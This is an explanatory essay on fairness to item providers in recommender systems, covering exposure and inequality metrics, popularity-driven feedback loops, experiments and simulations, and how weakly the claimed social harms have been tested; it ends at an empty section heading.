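# Unfairness to providers in recommender systems: stereotypes, political polarisation and the loss of new businesses

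## What is provider fairness, and who says that ignoring it harms society?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, buy or play. For example, Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, recommends products, and Spotify, a music streaming service, recommends songs. The people and organisations that supply the items are called providers. They include potters on Etsy, bands on Spotify, and authors, news outlets and politicians on other platforms. Provider fairness is the requirement that providers get a justifiable share of the attention that recommendations bring, or of the resulting income and reputation. Some researchers warn that systems built without regard to provider fairness harm society as well as providers, by reinforcing stereotypes, polarising politics and depriving new businesses of demand.

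### The parties to a recommendation

Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, describe a recommender as a function that takes a user, an item and a record of past interactions, such as ratings, clicks or purchases, and returns a score. The system then ranks the items by score. The dominant scoring method is collaborative filtering, which recommends items that users with similar histories chose. If many people who bought a certain walnut bowl also bought a certain linen apron, the next buyer of the bowl will probably see the apron. The method doesn't need descriptions of the items, but it does need past interactions, and a potter who opened her shop yesterday has none. Researchers call this problem cold start. They use the term popularity bias for the tendency to recommend already popular items more than their past popularity or quality warrants.

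The computer scientist Robin Burke's *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) distinguishes the users who receive recommendations (called consumers), the providers, and the platform that runs the system and gains something from a good match. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds other parties who have a stake, using a music service as an example. A songwriter earns royalties when the service plays a song, although the recommended item is the performing artist's recording. A concert venue may sell more tickets if listeners discover a band due to play there. In job recommendation, a government agency that enforces anti-discrimination law has a stake without using the system. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) also includes the people whom the items are about, such as those who appear in a news story.

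These interests can conflict, for example when a streaming service could earn more by favouring famous artists but doing so would hurt those still trying to build an audience. Spotify discloses that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations in some cases. Burke and colleagues say such openness is rare in the industry.

### Exposure, and fairness to whom

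What providers compete for is exposure: the attention that an item or provider can expect from where and how often the system shows it. Position matters because of position bias, users' tendency to attend to the top of a list whatever is there. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, put the two together in a formula:

Exposure of item i = sum over positions j of P(i, j) × v(j)

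Here P(i, j) is the probability that the system puts item i at position j, and v(j) is the share of users who look at position j.

Their example shows why this quantity needs watching. A job site ranks six applicants for a software post. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Ranking by relevance puts all the men on top. If attention falls off as 1/log(1 + position), a standard assumption, and the top place counts as 1, the men average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39. A difference of 0.03 in average relevance has cost the women 45% of the exposure that the men get. (Singh and Joachims give the loss as 30%, which seems to be the absolute difference between the two averages, 0.32.)

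Burke distinguished two kinds of fairness in recommender systems. Consumer fairness, or C-fairness, concerns how the system treats the people who receive recommendations. It is the only kind at issue when a credit card company recommends its own offers, because every product comes from the same bank. Provider fairness, or P-fairness, concerns how the system treats those who supply what it recommends. Burke's main example was Kiva, a site whose members make interest-free loans to entrepreneurs around the world. The lenders are in effect donors, with no direct gain, so if Kiva were to recommend loans, the fairness question would be how the capital is distributed among those seeking it. Some platforms face both questions. A rental site may owe minority tenants the same choice of homes as white tenants, and minority landlords the same flow of well-qualified applicants as white landlords.

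Burke also noted that the provider's side is harder to manage, because providers have to wait for a suitable user to come to the system and ask for recommendations. For a small provider, that may happen only rarely. His Etsy example anticipates the later worry about new businesses. The marketplace may want newcomers to get a reasonable share of recommendations even though they have had fewer shoppers than established sellers. He based this on Etsy's business model and the wish to avoid domination by a few sellers, and did not think the law would necessarily require it.

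### Three targets that pull apart

Judging whether a provider gets too little exposure requires a standard for how much it should get. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) lists three targets that researchers often use. Parity gives each group of providers the same total exposure. Catalogue share gives each group exposure in proportion to its number of items on the platform. The relevance target gives each group exposure in proportion to the number of its items that suit the request.

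Suppose a music service has 100 units of exposure to divide between 800 songs from major labels and 200 from independent artists. For one listener, 30 of the major-label songs and 20 of the independent ones are relevant. Parity requires 50 units for each group. Dividing exposure by catalogue share gives the majors 80 units and the independents 20, while dividing it by relevance gives them 60 and 40. If the service gives the independents 30 units, they get too little by parity and relevance but too much by catalogue share. The three targets agree only if both groups have the same number of songs and the same number of relevant songs, which is rare.

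The conflict also appears in real data. Singh and Joachims compared a plain relevance ranking of articles from two news sources with two fairer rankings. In the plain ranking, one source's articles began at position 5. A rule of equal average exposure per article, which amounts to the catalogue-share target, moved them up to position 1 or 2. A rule that tied exposure to relevance changed little, because the plain ranking already came close to satisfying it.

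Each choice has drawbacks. Equal exposure per item ignores quality. If the women in the job example had scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would produce the same ranking as before, and roughly every second place would go to someone almost no employer wants. Basing exposure on relevance takes quality into account, but relevance scores can themselves reflect bias. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small lead could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced, and that estimates learned from clicks can be biased because users click only on what they see. They expect no single definition to suit every case, since a candidate for a job has a stronger claim to be seen than a book in a library. I think that is right, and it means that a finding of "unfair exposure" tells us little unless we know what exposure was counted as fair.

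### The exposure gap

One measure of provider unfairness comes from the paper whose warning about society gives this subject its shape. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022), in *CPFair*, propose a method of re-ranking, which means reordering a finished recommendation list to meet a further goal such as fairer exposure. They divide the items into a short head, the few with most of the interactions (here the top 20%), and a long tail, the many with few. Their measure is

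Exposure gap = mean exposure of short-head items − mean exposure of long-tail items

In a hypothetical example, ten items share 100 recommendation slots. Two popular items get 40 slots each, and the other eight get 2.5 each. The gap between the average popular item and the average unpopular item is 40 − 2.5 = 37.5 slots. It would be zero if both averages were 10.

The figures that Naghiaei and colleagues report don't quite follow the printed formula. For one standard algorithm on data from Epinions, a consumer review site, short-head items took 82.81% of the recommendations and long-tail items 17.19%. The reported gap, 0.6562, is the difference between these shares. Calculated that way, the gap in the ten-item example is 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points. It would reach zero once the two popular items had 25 slots each and the other eight had 6.25 each, so a popular item would still get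 four times the exposure of an unpopular one. The printed formula therefore measures how far each group is from its share of the catalogue, while the published figures measure how far the two groups are from equal shares of the recommendations.

Both versions leave out relevance, and they compare items rather than providers. A seller with one bestseller and forty slow products has items in both groups, and a little-played song may belong to a large record company. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis note in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* that a provider may get enough exposure overall while the system keeps recommending only a few of its products.

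### Where the three-harm claim comes from

In their introduction, Naghiaei and colleagues write that uncorrected biases and imbalances in the data "could lead to stereotypes, polarization of political opinions, and the loss of emerging business". This sentence covers unfairness to users as well as to providers. They cite no source for it and do not explain how a skewed list of films or office supplies would cause any of the three harms. In their conclusion, they warn more loosely of "societal discrimination and polarization of opinions and retail businesses", which replaces stereotypes with discrimination and leaves it unclear what happens to the businesses. Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024) repeat the original sentence word for word, again without a citation, in a longer journal version, *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*.

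The 2022 paper is the source of the warning's wording, but its experiments could not have tested the warning, so any evidence has to come from elsewhere. Naghiaei and colleagues used eight public datasets covering films, music, books, places to visit, shopping and product reviews. They compared popular items with unpopular ones, and the most active 5% of users with the rest. They did not record creators' gender or ethnicity, or measure beliefs, political opinions or firms' sales. They also followed the ordinary practice of removing items with too few ratings, which tends to exclude the newest items, the ones that matter most to an emerging business.

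Other researchers make similar claims, some with more support. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, a paper written mostly at Amazon Music, list harms of popularity bias to creators, users, platforms and society, including lost income, political polarisation and the reinforcement of women's under-representation among artists. They cite earlier work for these harms and test none of them, since their experiments concern how well recommendations match a user's taste for famous or obscure items. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) also cites earlier research for the view that popularity bias can make it harder for new providers to do well. Shafiloo and colleagues warn that neglecting fairness can make a marketplace less diverse and discourage providers from taking part.

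Other researchers in the field are more cautious. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish distributional harm, which withholds income or opportunity, from representational harm, which lies in how a group is portrayed. They acknowledge that not every harm they discuss has been observed in practice. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues surveyed the literature in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) and found that most papers do not make clear which moral claim they address or who makes it. Yashar Deldjoo, the survey's first author, is also one of the 2022 paper's three authors.

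### Four links to test

Ignoring provider fairness causes any of the three harms only if a series of conditions holds, and each condition can fail independently.

The first condition is that the system gives providers exposure that is more unequal than some defensible target allows. A skewed distribution alone does not prove this, because even a fair system that follows relevance will show two of ten products more often if they really are much better than the others.

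The next concern is that the gap may grow over time through a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. A widening gap is a bigger problem than a constant one, and a large harm could in principle start from a trivial initial difference. Growth is not strictly necessary to the argument, since a fixed gap can also hurt a new seller, but much of the alarm depends on it.

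The exposure must then change something for people or firms. Listeners who rarely hear women would have to form different beliefs about women as musicians. A new shop would have to lose sales that it could not win back through advertising, search engines or its own website. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders, cautions that echo chambers may exist without the recommender having caused them, and that a study of a single moment may miss effects that build up slowly.

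Finally, the individual effects must add up to a social harm. A sale lost by one shop often goes to another, so the "loss of emerging business" requires that fewer good firms start or survive overall. In politics, the harm could be ideological polarisation (the distance between people's political opinions) or affective polarisation (dislike of people on the other political side). A reader whose news becomes more one-sided has not become more polarised in either sense if her opinions and her feelings about opponents stay the same.

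A wide exposure gap between popular and unpopular items is also a much weaker reason to worry about political division than about new sellers. *T-RECS* attributes the concentration of markets to a preference for popular items, but attributes polarisation to filter bubbles, in which a system keeps showing users content similar to what they chose before. The exposure gap measures only the preference for popular items. In its extreme form, that preference would show everyone the same few news sources, conservatives and liberals alike.

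## How does a recommender turn a small gap between providers into a large one?

An online shop sells two equally good bowls, one with 55 past sales and the other with 45. In each round, 1,000 visitors arrive, the shop shows them only the bestseller, and 10% of them buy it. After one round, the bestseller has 155 of the 200 sales, or 77.5%. After five rounds, it has 555 of 600, or 92.5%. The second bowl has had no sales in that time, although 10% of the visitors would have bought it if they had seen it.

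The result depends on how the shop turns past sales into exposure. Here is the leader's expected share under four rules, with total sales fixed at 100 a round:

| What visitors see | After one round | After five rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 77.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Both bowls in a list, leader on top | 58.2% | 60.3% | 61.3% |
| One bowl, chosen in proportion to past sales | 55% | 55% | 55% |
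| One bowl, chosen by a coin toss | 52.5% | 50.8% | 50% |

The second row assumes that the lower place gets 63% of the attention of the top one, the same standard assumption as in the job-site example. A gap grows when a lead in sales brings a more than proportional lead in exposure. Under the proportional rule, the gap stays the same on average, though chance can still widen or narrow it. If the shop updated the proportions after every sale, the leader would end up with between 50% and 60% of sales about two-thirds of the time. If both bowls had started with one sale each, every final split would be equally likely.

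### Round the loop

Real recommenders rarely rank by raw sales, but several of their ordinary features push them towards the first row of the table.

The problem starts with a lack of data, because a bowl with three buyers gives collaborative filtering little to work with. Many items have similarly little data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used a public dataset of a million Spotify playlists in which close to half of the tracks occur only once. Even excellent early results are weak evidence. Two sales from ten viewings is a purchase rate of 20%, but a bowl that appeals to only 5% of viewers would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

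*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that many recommenders learn to predict users' immediate responses, such as clicks and purchases. This training objective favours safe guesses. Suppose that 30% of shoppers would click on a plain white mug and 5% on a mug shaped like a walrus, and that the system cannot tell these shoppers apart. The white mug is the better guess for every shopper, so it gets all of the exposure although it is only six times as popular.

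Limited space also widens the gap. If a music service recommends ten songs, the song in eleventh place isn't recommended, however close its score is to the tenth song's. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's main experiment shows how much this threshold matters, using simulated fans who add a new song to playlists they control. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had little effect, but it worked far better to put it next to carefully chosen songs, so that it reached the top of the ranking in particular contexts. With as few as 60 playlists, fans could get the model to recommend the song up to 25 times as often as its frequency in the training data would suggest.

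Among the items that do appear, the first ones get most of the attention. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) modelled this by multiplying an item's appeal by its rank to the power of −0.8, which roughly matches observed click rates. In this model, an item in tenth place keeps 16% of its appeal.

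Position affects attention less predictably on streaming services, which show several rows of items rather than one list. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed the gaze and clicks of 87 people choosing films on a page like Netflix's. Films at the start of a row attracted far more of both, and some positions got no clicks across 2,375 screens. However, the experimenters had sorted each row by popularity, so the films at the start were also the most popular. The order of the rows was random, so the finding in *Riding the Carousel* (2025) that viewers favour the top two rows is better evidence of position bias. Kang and colleagues also found that standard assumptions about attention, which come from web search, fit these pages poorly. Exposure formulas built for lists may therefore misstate the gap between providers on a streaming service.

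Finally, the system retrains on behaviour that it has influenced. A purchase log records what people bought, and cannot show what they would have bought from a different list. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, put the effect into a formula. Let P be the average popularity of the items in a dataset of D interactions. Users then add K interactions with recommended items, whose average popularity is higher by θ. The new average is

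P + K × θ / (D + K)

With 900 old interactions, 100 new ones and θ = 20, the average rises by 2. The next recommendations start from this higher average, and the cycle repeats. The derivation shows how a tilt towards popular items accumulates. It assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it doesn't show that every system has such a tilt.

### How unequal the recommendations are

Researchers usually summarise this kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient. It is based on the average difference between two randomly chosen items, scaled so that 0 means all items do equally well and values near 1 mean that one item gets almost everything:

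G = sum over all pairs (i, j) of |x(i) − x(j)|, divided by (2 × n² × average x)

Here x(i) is the exposure or sales of item i, n is the number of items, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Suppose again that ten items share 100 recommendation slots. Two items get 40 slots each, and the other eight get 2.5 each. Of the 100 ordered pairs, 32 combine a popular item with an unpopular one and differ by 37.5 slots. The other pairs have no difference, so the sum is 32 × 37.5 = 1,200 and G = 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.6.

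Baumann and Mendler-Dünner calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.87 for how a model developed by Deezer, a music streaming service, distributed recommendations among artists. The top 10% of artists got 80% of the recommendations. That split alone would give a coefficient of 0.70 if artists within each group had equal shares, so there must also be large gaps within the groups. Deezer has used this model for all its users, but the researchers trained it on the Spotify playlists, so the coefficient may be different for artists on Deezer.

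The recommender does not cause all of that inequality. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that demand for most kinds of item is uneven to begin with, and calls this the natural bias in the data. The Deezer model gives better evidence of amplification, because it recommended common songs disproportionately often. A plot of songs' recommendation frequency against their frequency in the training data had a slope of about 1.8, where a slope of 1 would mean that the two matched. Many rare songs got no recommendations.

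Amplification can also be useful. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that it may bring a high-quality item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because it is good or because the system promoted it.

### The Music Lab experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) separated the effect of a song's quality from the effect of an early lead. On a website set up for the experiment, 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The rest could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each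 song. The experiment had two versions with different participants, and in each version the researchers divided those who saw the counts into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people. Each world showed only its own download counts, which began at zero, so the same market could develop eight times.

In the first version, every participant saw the songs in a random order. The Gini coefficient of downloads was higher in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the group without them. In the second version, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs sorted by number of downloads, and inequality was even greater. Success was also harder to predict. A song's market share varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any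 other result was possible.

The first version is good evidence that visible popularity alone increases inequality, because the songs' positions were random. The second is closer to a recommender, but participants both saw the download counts and found the most downloaded songs at the top, so the results don't show how much position bias added. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first version and 74% in the second. The site did not personalise anything, whereas a recommender can send different listeners to different songs. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it.

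*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Quality seems to limit, though only loosely, how much false popularity can help a song.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

The Music Lab had no algorithm that retrained on its users' choices. Outside researchers can rarely experiment with such an algorithm on a real platform, so most simulate one.

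In an early and influential simulation, Chaney and colleagues compared systems that trained once with systems that retrained at every step. When the system trained once, the 100 simulated users became slightly more alike in what they consumed, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. With repeated retraining, users kept growing more alike, but their enjoyment of the items did not rise to match. The choice of algorithm also affected providers. Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that describes users and items by a few hidden traits, made users about as similar as a method based on item descriptions did, but spread consumption less equally across items.

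Mansoury and colleagues began with a million real film ratings by 6,040 people and ran three algorithms through 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three. The share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell, most clearly for an algorithm that had started with fairly broad coverage.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) made the simulated users more realistic by starting from purchase histories on Amazon and listening histories on Last.fm, a music site. They retrained eight algorithms every month for two simulated years, and varied how often users followed the recommendations. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for one algorithm was 0.71 when users ignored its recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. The effects on Last.fm were mild, and one simple method,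 which recommends items that often occur together in users' histories, gave less popular artists more listeners. In both datasets the growth in concentration slowed over time, which suggests that it levels off.

The figure of 0.95 is only limited evidence about sellers, because the items in the Amazon simulation, such as "coffee" and "electrical outlet", look like types of product rather than individual products. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work that also found growing concentration, describes its data as purchases across 1,561 categories. Even if everyone buys coffee, they may buy it from many different roasters.

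All these results depend on assumptions about how people choose. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, users pick films by their place in the list, whether or not they would enjoy them. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users have fixed tastes and consume exactly one item at every step, so they can't reject a poor list and do something else. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, users who ignore the recommendations choose from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they often chose before and 20% random unfamiliar ones, so popularity affects their choices even without a recommender. Assuming that users take whatever is at the top almost guarantees a strong feedback loop. Such a simulation can show that the mechanism is possible and which designs make it worse, but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

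Small technical choices can also change the conclusion. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months reproducing the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. They first measured similarity between users with the same true tastes, whereas the original measured it between users whom the algorithm represented as similar, a difference of one line among hundreds of lines of code. Every recommender made users more alike than ideal recommendations would under the original measure, but two of the main algorithms made them less alike under the other. This undermines the finding about users more than the finding about unequal consumption, which uses a different measure.

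Theory does not imply that the loop always keeps widening the gap, either. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a related loop on the users' side, in which a majority supplies most of the data and recommendations get worse for people with niche tastes. They derived conditions under which this bias must emerge, and others under which the system can keep both groups of users. They tested the theory on synthetic data and on logs from a commercial music service.

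### When the loop weakens

The simplest way to limit the gap is for people to find items without the recommender. Suppose half of the 100 sales in each round come through search, and these buyers divide evenly between the two bowls. The leader then gets 75 sales a round instead of 100. Its share is 71.7% after five rounds and approaches 75% rather than 100%. If four fifths of sales come through search, its share approaches 60%. Users who ignore recommendations have the same effect. But search helps only if it does not favour bestsellers itself, because results that put the leading bowl first also add to its lead.

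Editorial choice is a less reliable way to limit the gap. Suppose the shop's staff feature the second bowl for one round and it makes all 100 sales, giving it a lead of 145 to 55. If the shop then goes back to showing only the bestseller, the second bowl will have 90.8% of all sales four rounds later. The staff have changed which bowl sells most, but the market is almost as unequal as before. To reduce the inequality, they would have to keep intervening or change the ranking rule.

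Exploration means deliberately showing some items whose appeal is still uncertain. Klimashevskaia, in *Popularity Bias as Ethical and Technical Issue in Recommendation*, argues that newcomers would never get equal exposure without some special treatment. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds that when a system is unsure what a user wants, more varied recommendations can be fairer and also improve its predictions. In the two-bowl shop, exploration might mean showing the second bowl to 100 of the 1,000 visitors. That alone achieves little, because the leader still makes 90% of the sales. But the shop can now see that both bowls sell to 10% of the people who view them, so they tie if it ranks them by that rate instead of by total sales.

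Su and colleagues tested exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided users and videos into two groups, so that people in each group saw only that group's videos. In one group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it lost this help and competed normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group than in the other got at least 10,000 further positive reactions, and the increase was similar at 1 million and 10 million. The ordinary system had evidently been overlooking many videos that people would have liked. However, among the videos that passed 10,000, success was distributed in much the same way in both groups, so there is no sign that exploration made success more equal among them.

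## How have researchers documented these harms?

The experiment on the short-video platform is unusual because most studies of provider fairness never show recommendations to anyone. Researchers can draw on five kinds of evidence: tests on stored datasets, simulations, platform logs, outside audits, and randomised experiments with people or firms. The first two are easy to run and can show that exposure is unequal, but not that unequal exposure changes beliefs, votes or the survival of businesses.

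### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose an online bookshop rarely recommends first novels. Critics say this drives new authors out of the trade and leaves readers with a low opinion of them.

To test a recommender algorithm on stored data, a researcher hides part of a record of past book ratings or purchases, trains the algorithm on the rest and checks whether it recommends the hidden books. The resulting lists also show how much exposure first novels would get. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, explains that such tests can rule out weak algorithms before researchers pay for trials with people. But no reader sees the lists, so the test can't show whether the recommendations would change anyone's opinion of new authors, or whether a publisher would drop one of those authors for poor sales.

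Stored data is particularly weak evidence about newcomers. Researchers usually remove items with few interactions before testing, which cut Rampisela's Last.fm dataset by 84%, from 17,632 items to 2,823. Tests on stored data also usually count an item as irrelevant if the user has not rated it, so recommending an obscure first novel to a reader who would have loved it counts as a mistake if she never came across it.

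A simulation adds reactions and the passage of time, but the researcher has to write the rules for those reactions. If simulated readers are programmed to think a little less of new authors after every list that omits them, their opinion will fall because of that rule. The same goes for a simulated voter who drifts towards whatever he reads, or a simulated shop that closes when its sales drop below a set level. Simulations would be better evidence about beliefs or closures if the rules came from observations of real people and firms.

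Platform logs record what the real system showed and what users did next. The bookshop could compare sales of the first novels it recommended often with sales of those it recommended rarely. If the first group sold 500 copies each and the second 50, some of that difference would exist even without the recommendations, because the system promotes books it expects to sell. A sudden change to the algorithm allows a better comparison, because similar books then get different exposure for reasons unrelated to their appeal. However, logs usually cover only activity on the platform, not how a reader votes or what an author sells elsewhere, and outsiders can study them only if the company agrees.

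In an outside audit, researchers collect recommendations from the live system through test accounts or volunteers who share what they see. They can compare two test accounts that differ in a single respect to see whether the system treats them differently. Audits provide direct evidence of what a real platform recommends, but researchers can't use test accounts to study whether recommendations change people's opinions. They can study this with volunteers, who may not be typical users. The survey by Deldjoo and colleagues includes a paper on the difficulty of auditing recommender systems.

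In a randomised experiment, researchers assign recommendations to participants by chance, so any later difference between large groups probably comes from the recommendations. For example, LinkedIn, a professional network, gave a random half of its recruiters candidate rankings that reflected the gender mix of the available pool. Researchers can also measure beliefs by questioning participants, or sales by following firms.

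Experiments on markets are hard to interpret because sellers compete. Suppose that 100 randomly chosen shops get extra exposure, and their combined sales rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a week. All the extra sales come from the 100 shops in the comparison group, whose total falls from 1,000 to 900. Comparing the two groups suggests a gain of 200 sales, but the promoted shops gained only 100 and total sales did not change. The short-video experiment reduced this problem by dividing the users as well as the videos, but it lasted three months, which is a short time for a business to fail or a stereotype to form.

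### What the literature reviews found

Fairness research relies mostly on stored data. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications and classified 157. Among 83 technical papers with experiments, six involved human participants and three reported field tests. Only 16 papers in the survey considered conditions that change over time, and three analysed cause and effect. More than a third used one of the MovieLens datasets of film ratings, some of which contain no sensitive attributes such as gender.

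Researchers typically take a target distribution of exposure as given and design an algorithm to approach it. They rarely ask who considers that distribution fair, or cite any public debate about whether, say, neglecting niche films is unfair. This helps explain why the survey found so many moral claims unexamined. People may not share the researchers' view of what is fair. In one study covered by the survey, an algorithm made job recommendations fairer with no loss of accuracy, but participants preferred the original recommendations.

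For their survey, Deldjoo and colleagues searched a computer science library for titles that combined words such as "fair" or "bias" with "recommend" or "ranking". This search will miss most work by economists and political scientists on how exposure affects firms and voters. The survey's counts therefore show that fairness researchers have seldom tested for social harm, but not whether researchers in other fields have.

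Naghiaei and colleagues made a smaller count of recent papers to show that few consider both sides of the market. They classified 49.1% as studying consumer fairness, 41.8% as studying producer fairness (their term for provider fairness) and 9.1% as studying both. A footnote says the figures come from 120 publications, but no whole number of papers out of 120 gives 49.1%. The percentages fit a total of 55 or 110. The discrepancy doesn't change the rough finding that provider fairness gets nearly as much attention as consumer fairness and that few papers study them together.

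Other reviews have similar gaps. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed over 60 papers and suggested that fair recommendations may help reduce polarisation by showing users more varied information, but it cited no study for this. Research on reducing bias in feedback loops is also thin. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* found only 24 studies that met its criteria.

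### When the metrics disagree

Even for exposure, which stored data can measure, the answer depends on the metric. Rampisela compared metrics that ask how evenly a system treats individual items. The simplest is coverage, the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user. Another is Jain's index, which engineers first used to check whether computer networks share capacity fairly:

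J = (sum of all x(i))² / (n × sum of all x(i)²)

Here x(i) is the number of times the system recommends item i, and n is the number of items. The index is 1 if all items get the same number of recommendations. In the earlier example, two items had 40 slots each and eight had 2.5 each. Coverage is 1 because every item appears, while Jain's index is 10,000 / (10 × 3,250), or 0.31.

The same thing happens with real data. These are some of Rampisela's results for the reduced Last.fm dataset, with ten recommendations for each of 1,859 users:

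| Algorithm | Coverage (higher is fairer) | Jain's index (higher is fairer) | Gini coefficient (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| ItemKNN | 0.433 | 0.051 | 0.908 |
| NGCF | 0.399 | 0.087 | 0.885 |
| MultiVAE | 0.683 | 0.134 | 0.781 |

ItemKNN recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, and NGCF and MultiVAE are neural networks. The best and worst algorithms in the table are the same by all three metrics, but the order of the middle two, ItemKNN and NGCF, depends on the metric. ItemKNN is fairer by coverage because it recommended 1,221 different items and NGCF recommended 1,127. NGCF is fairer by the other two metrics because it spread its recommendations more evenly. ItemKNN might be better for an unknown band that needs its first listeners, and NGCF for one that already has a few.

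The absolute scores are even harder to interpret. The same MultiVAE lists score 0.134 on Jain's index and 0.683 on coverage, although both scales run from 0 to 1. A low score may be close to the best possible. If 100 users get ten recommendations each from a catalogue of 5,000 items, coverage can't exceed 0.2, however fair the system is. Rampisela rescaled several metrics so that 0 and 1 stand for the least and most fair results that the number of recommendation slots allows.

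Some metrics fail outright. Entropy, another measure of evenness, uses the logarithm of each item's share of the recommendations. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and each of the seven algorithms that Rampisela tested left some items out, so the original formula gave none of them a score. A corrected version gave MultiVAE a score of 0.763. Another metric compares the exposure that each item gets from each user with the exposure it would get from random recommendations. It scored all seven algorithms at 0.00097, including the one that recommends the most popular items to everyone. Every user has ten slots with the same attention weights, so in a single round the total is the same whichever items fill them.

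*Fairness in Information Access Systems* points out that a shortage of one provider group in recommendations may signal either representational or distributional harm. Even a metric that works properly does not show which one is present. Researchers need evidence about users to confirm representational harm and evidence about providers to confirm distributional harm.

### Popularity as a substitute for identity

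Many studies divide items into popular and unpopular ones and treat the unpopular items as the disadvantaged group, instead of counting provider groups. Naghiaei and colleagues did this, and Deldjoo and colleagues found that popularity was often the deciding attribute in work on fairness to items. This method does not reliably identify disadvantaged providers, because unpopular items can belong to large companies and popular ones to newcomers.

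Suppose a music service has 100 songs, 20 of them popular and 80 unpopular. The popular songs get 80% of the exposure, and songs within each group share exposure equally. Newcomers made four of the popular songs and six of the unpopular ones, so they get 16% + 1.5% = 17.5% of the exposure. The service then re-ranks its lists to give each group 50%. This closes the gap between the two groups' shares, but the newcomers' share falls to 10% + 3.75% = 13.75%. If all ten of their songs had been unpopular, their share would have risen from 2.5% to 6.25%. How well popularity substitutes for information on who is a newcomer therefore depends on how much newcomers' songs and unpopular songs overlap, which researchers can't measure in a dataset without information on providers.

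The 2020 dissertation *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* describes the connection between less popular providers and protected groups as an open question. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* concludes that reducing popularity bias does not necessarily improve fairness, because that depends on the moral claim at stake.

Researchers rely on popularity because they can calculate it from any record of interactions, whereas data on providers' identity is scarce. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of recommenders that use large language models, argues that the lack of studies on social bias against providers reflects what researchers can measure more than how important the problem is. Deldjoo and colleagues add that privacy concerns make firms reluctant to share sensitive attributes.

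Guessing those attributes can itself do harm. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) rejects inferring authors' gender from names or faces as reductive and often based on stereotypes about how men and women look. Face recognition also identifies gender more accurately for people with lighter skin. *Who benefits from altmetrics?* (2023), a study of the online visibility of research papers, inferred gender from authors' first names and left out papers where it could not. Inferring gender from names is less accurate for non-Western names, so it can misrepresent some of the groups that fairness research is meant to help. Library cataloguers use a more careful method, relying on authors' own statements or the pronouns in their official biographies, but it leaves out anyone with no such record.

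This defence is convincing for gender and ethnicity, but much less so for new businesses. Platforms normally record when a seller joined, so nobody has to guess it from a name or photograph. The obstacles are that companies are reluctant to release the data and researchers tend to delete items with few interactions.

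## Do recommenders give women and other groups of creators less exposure?

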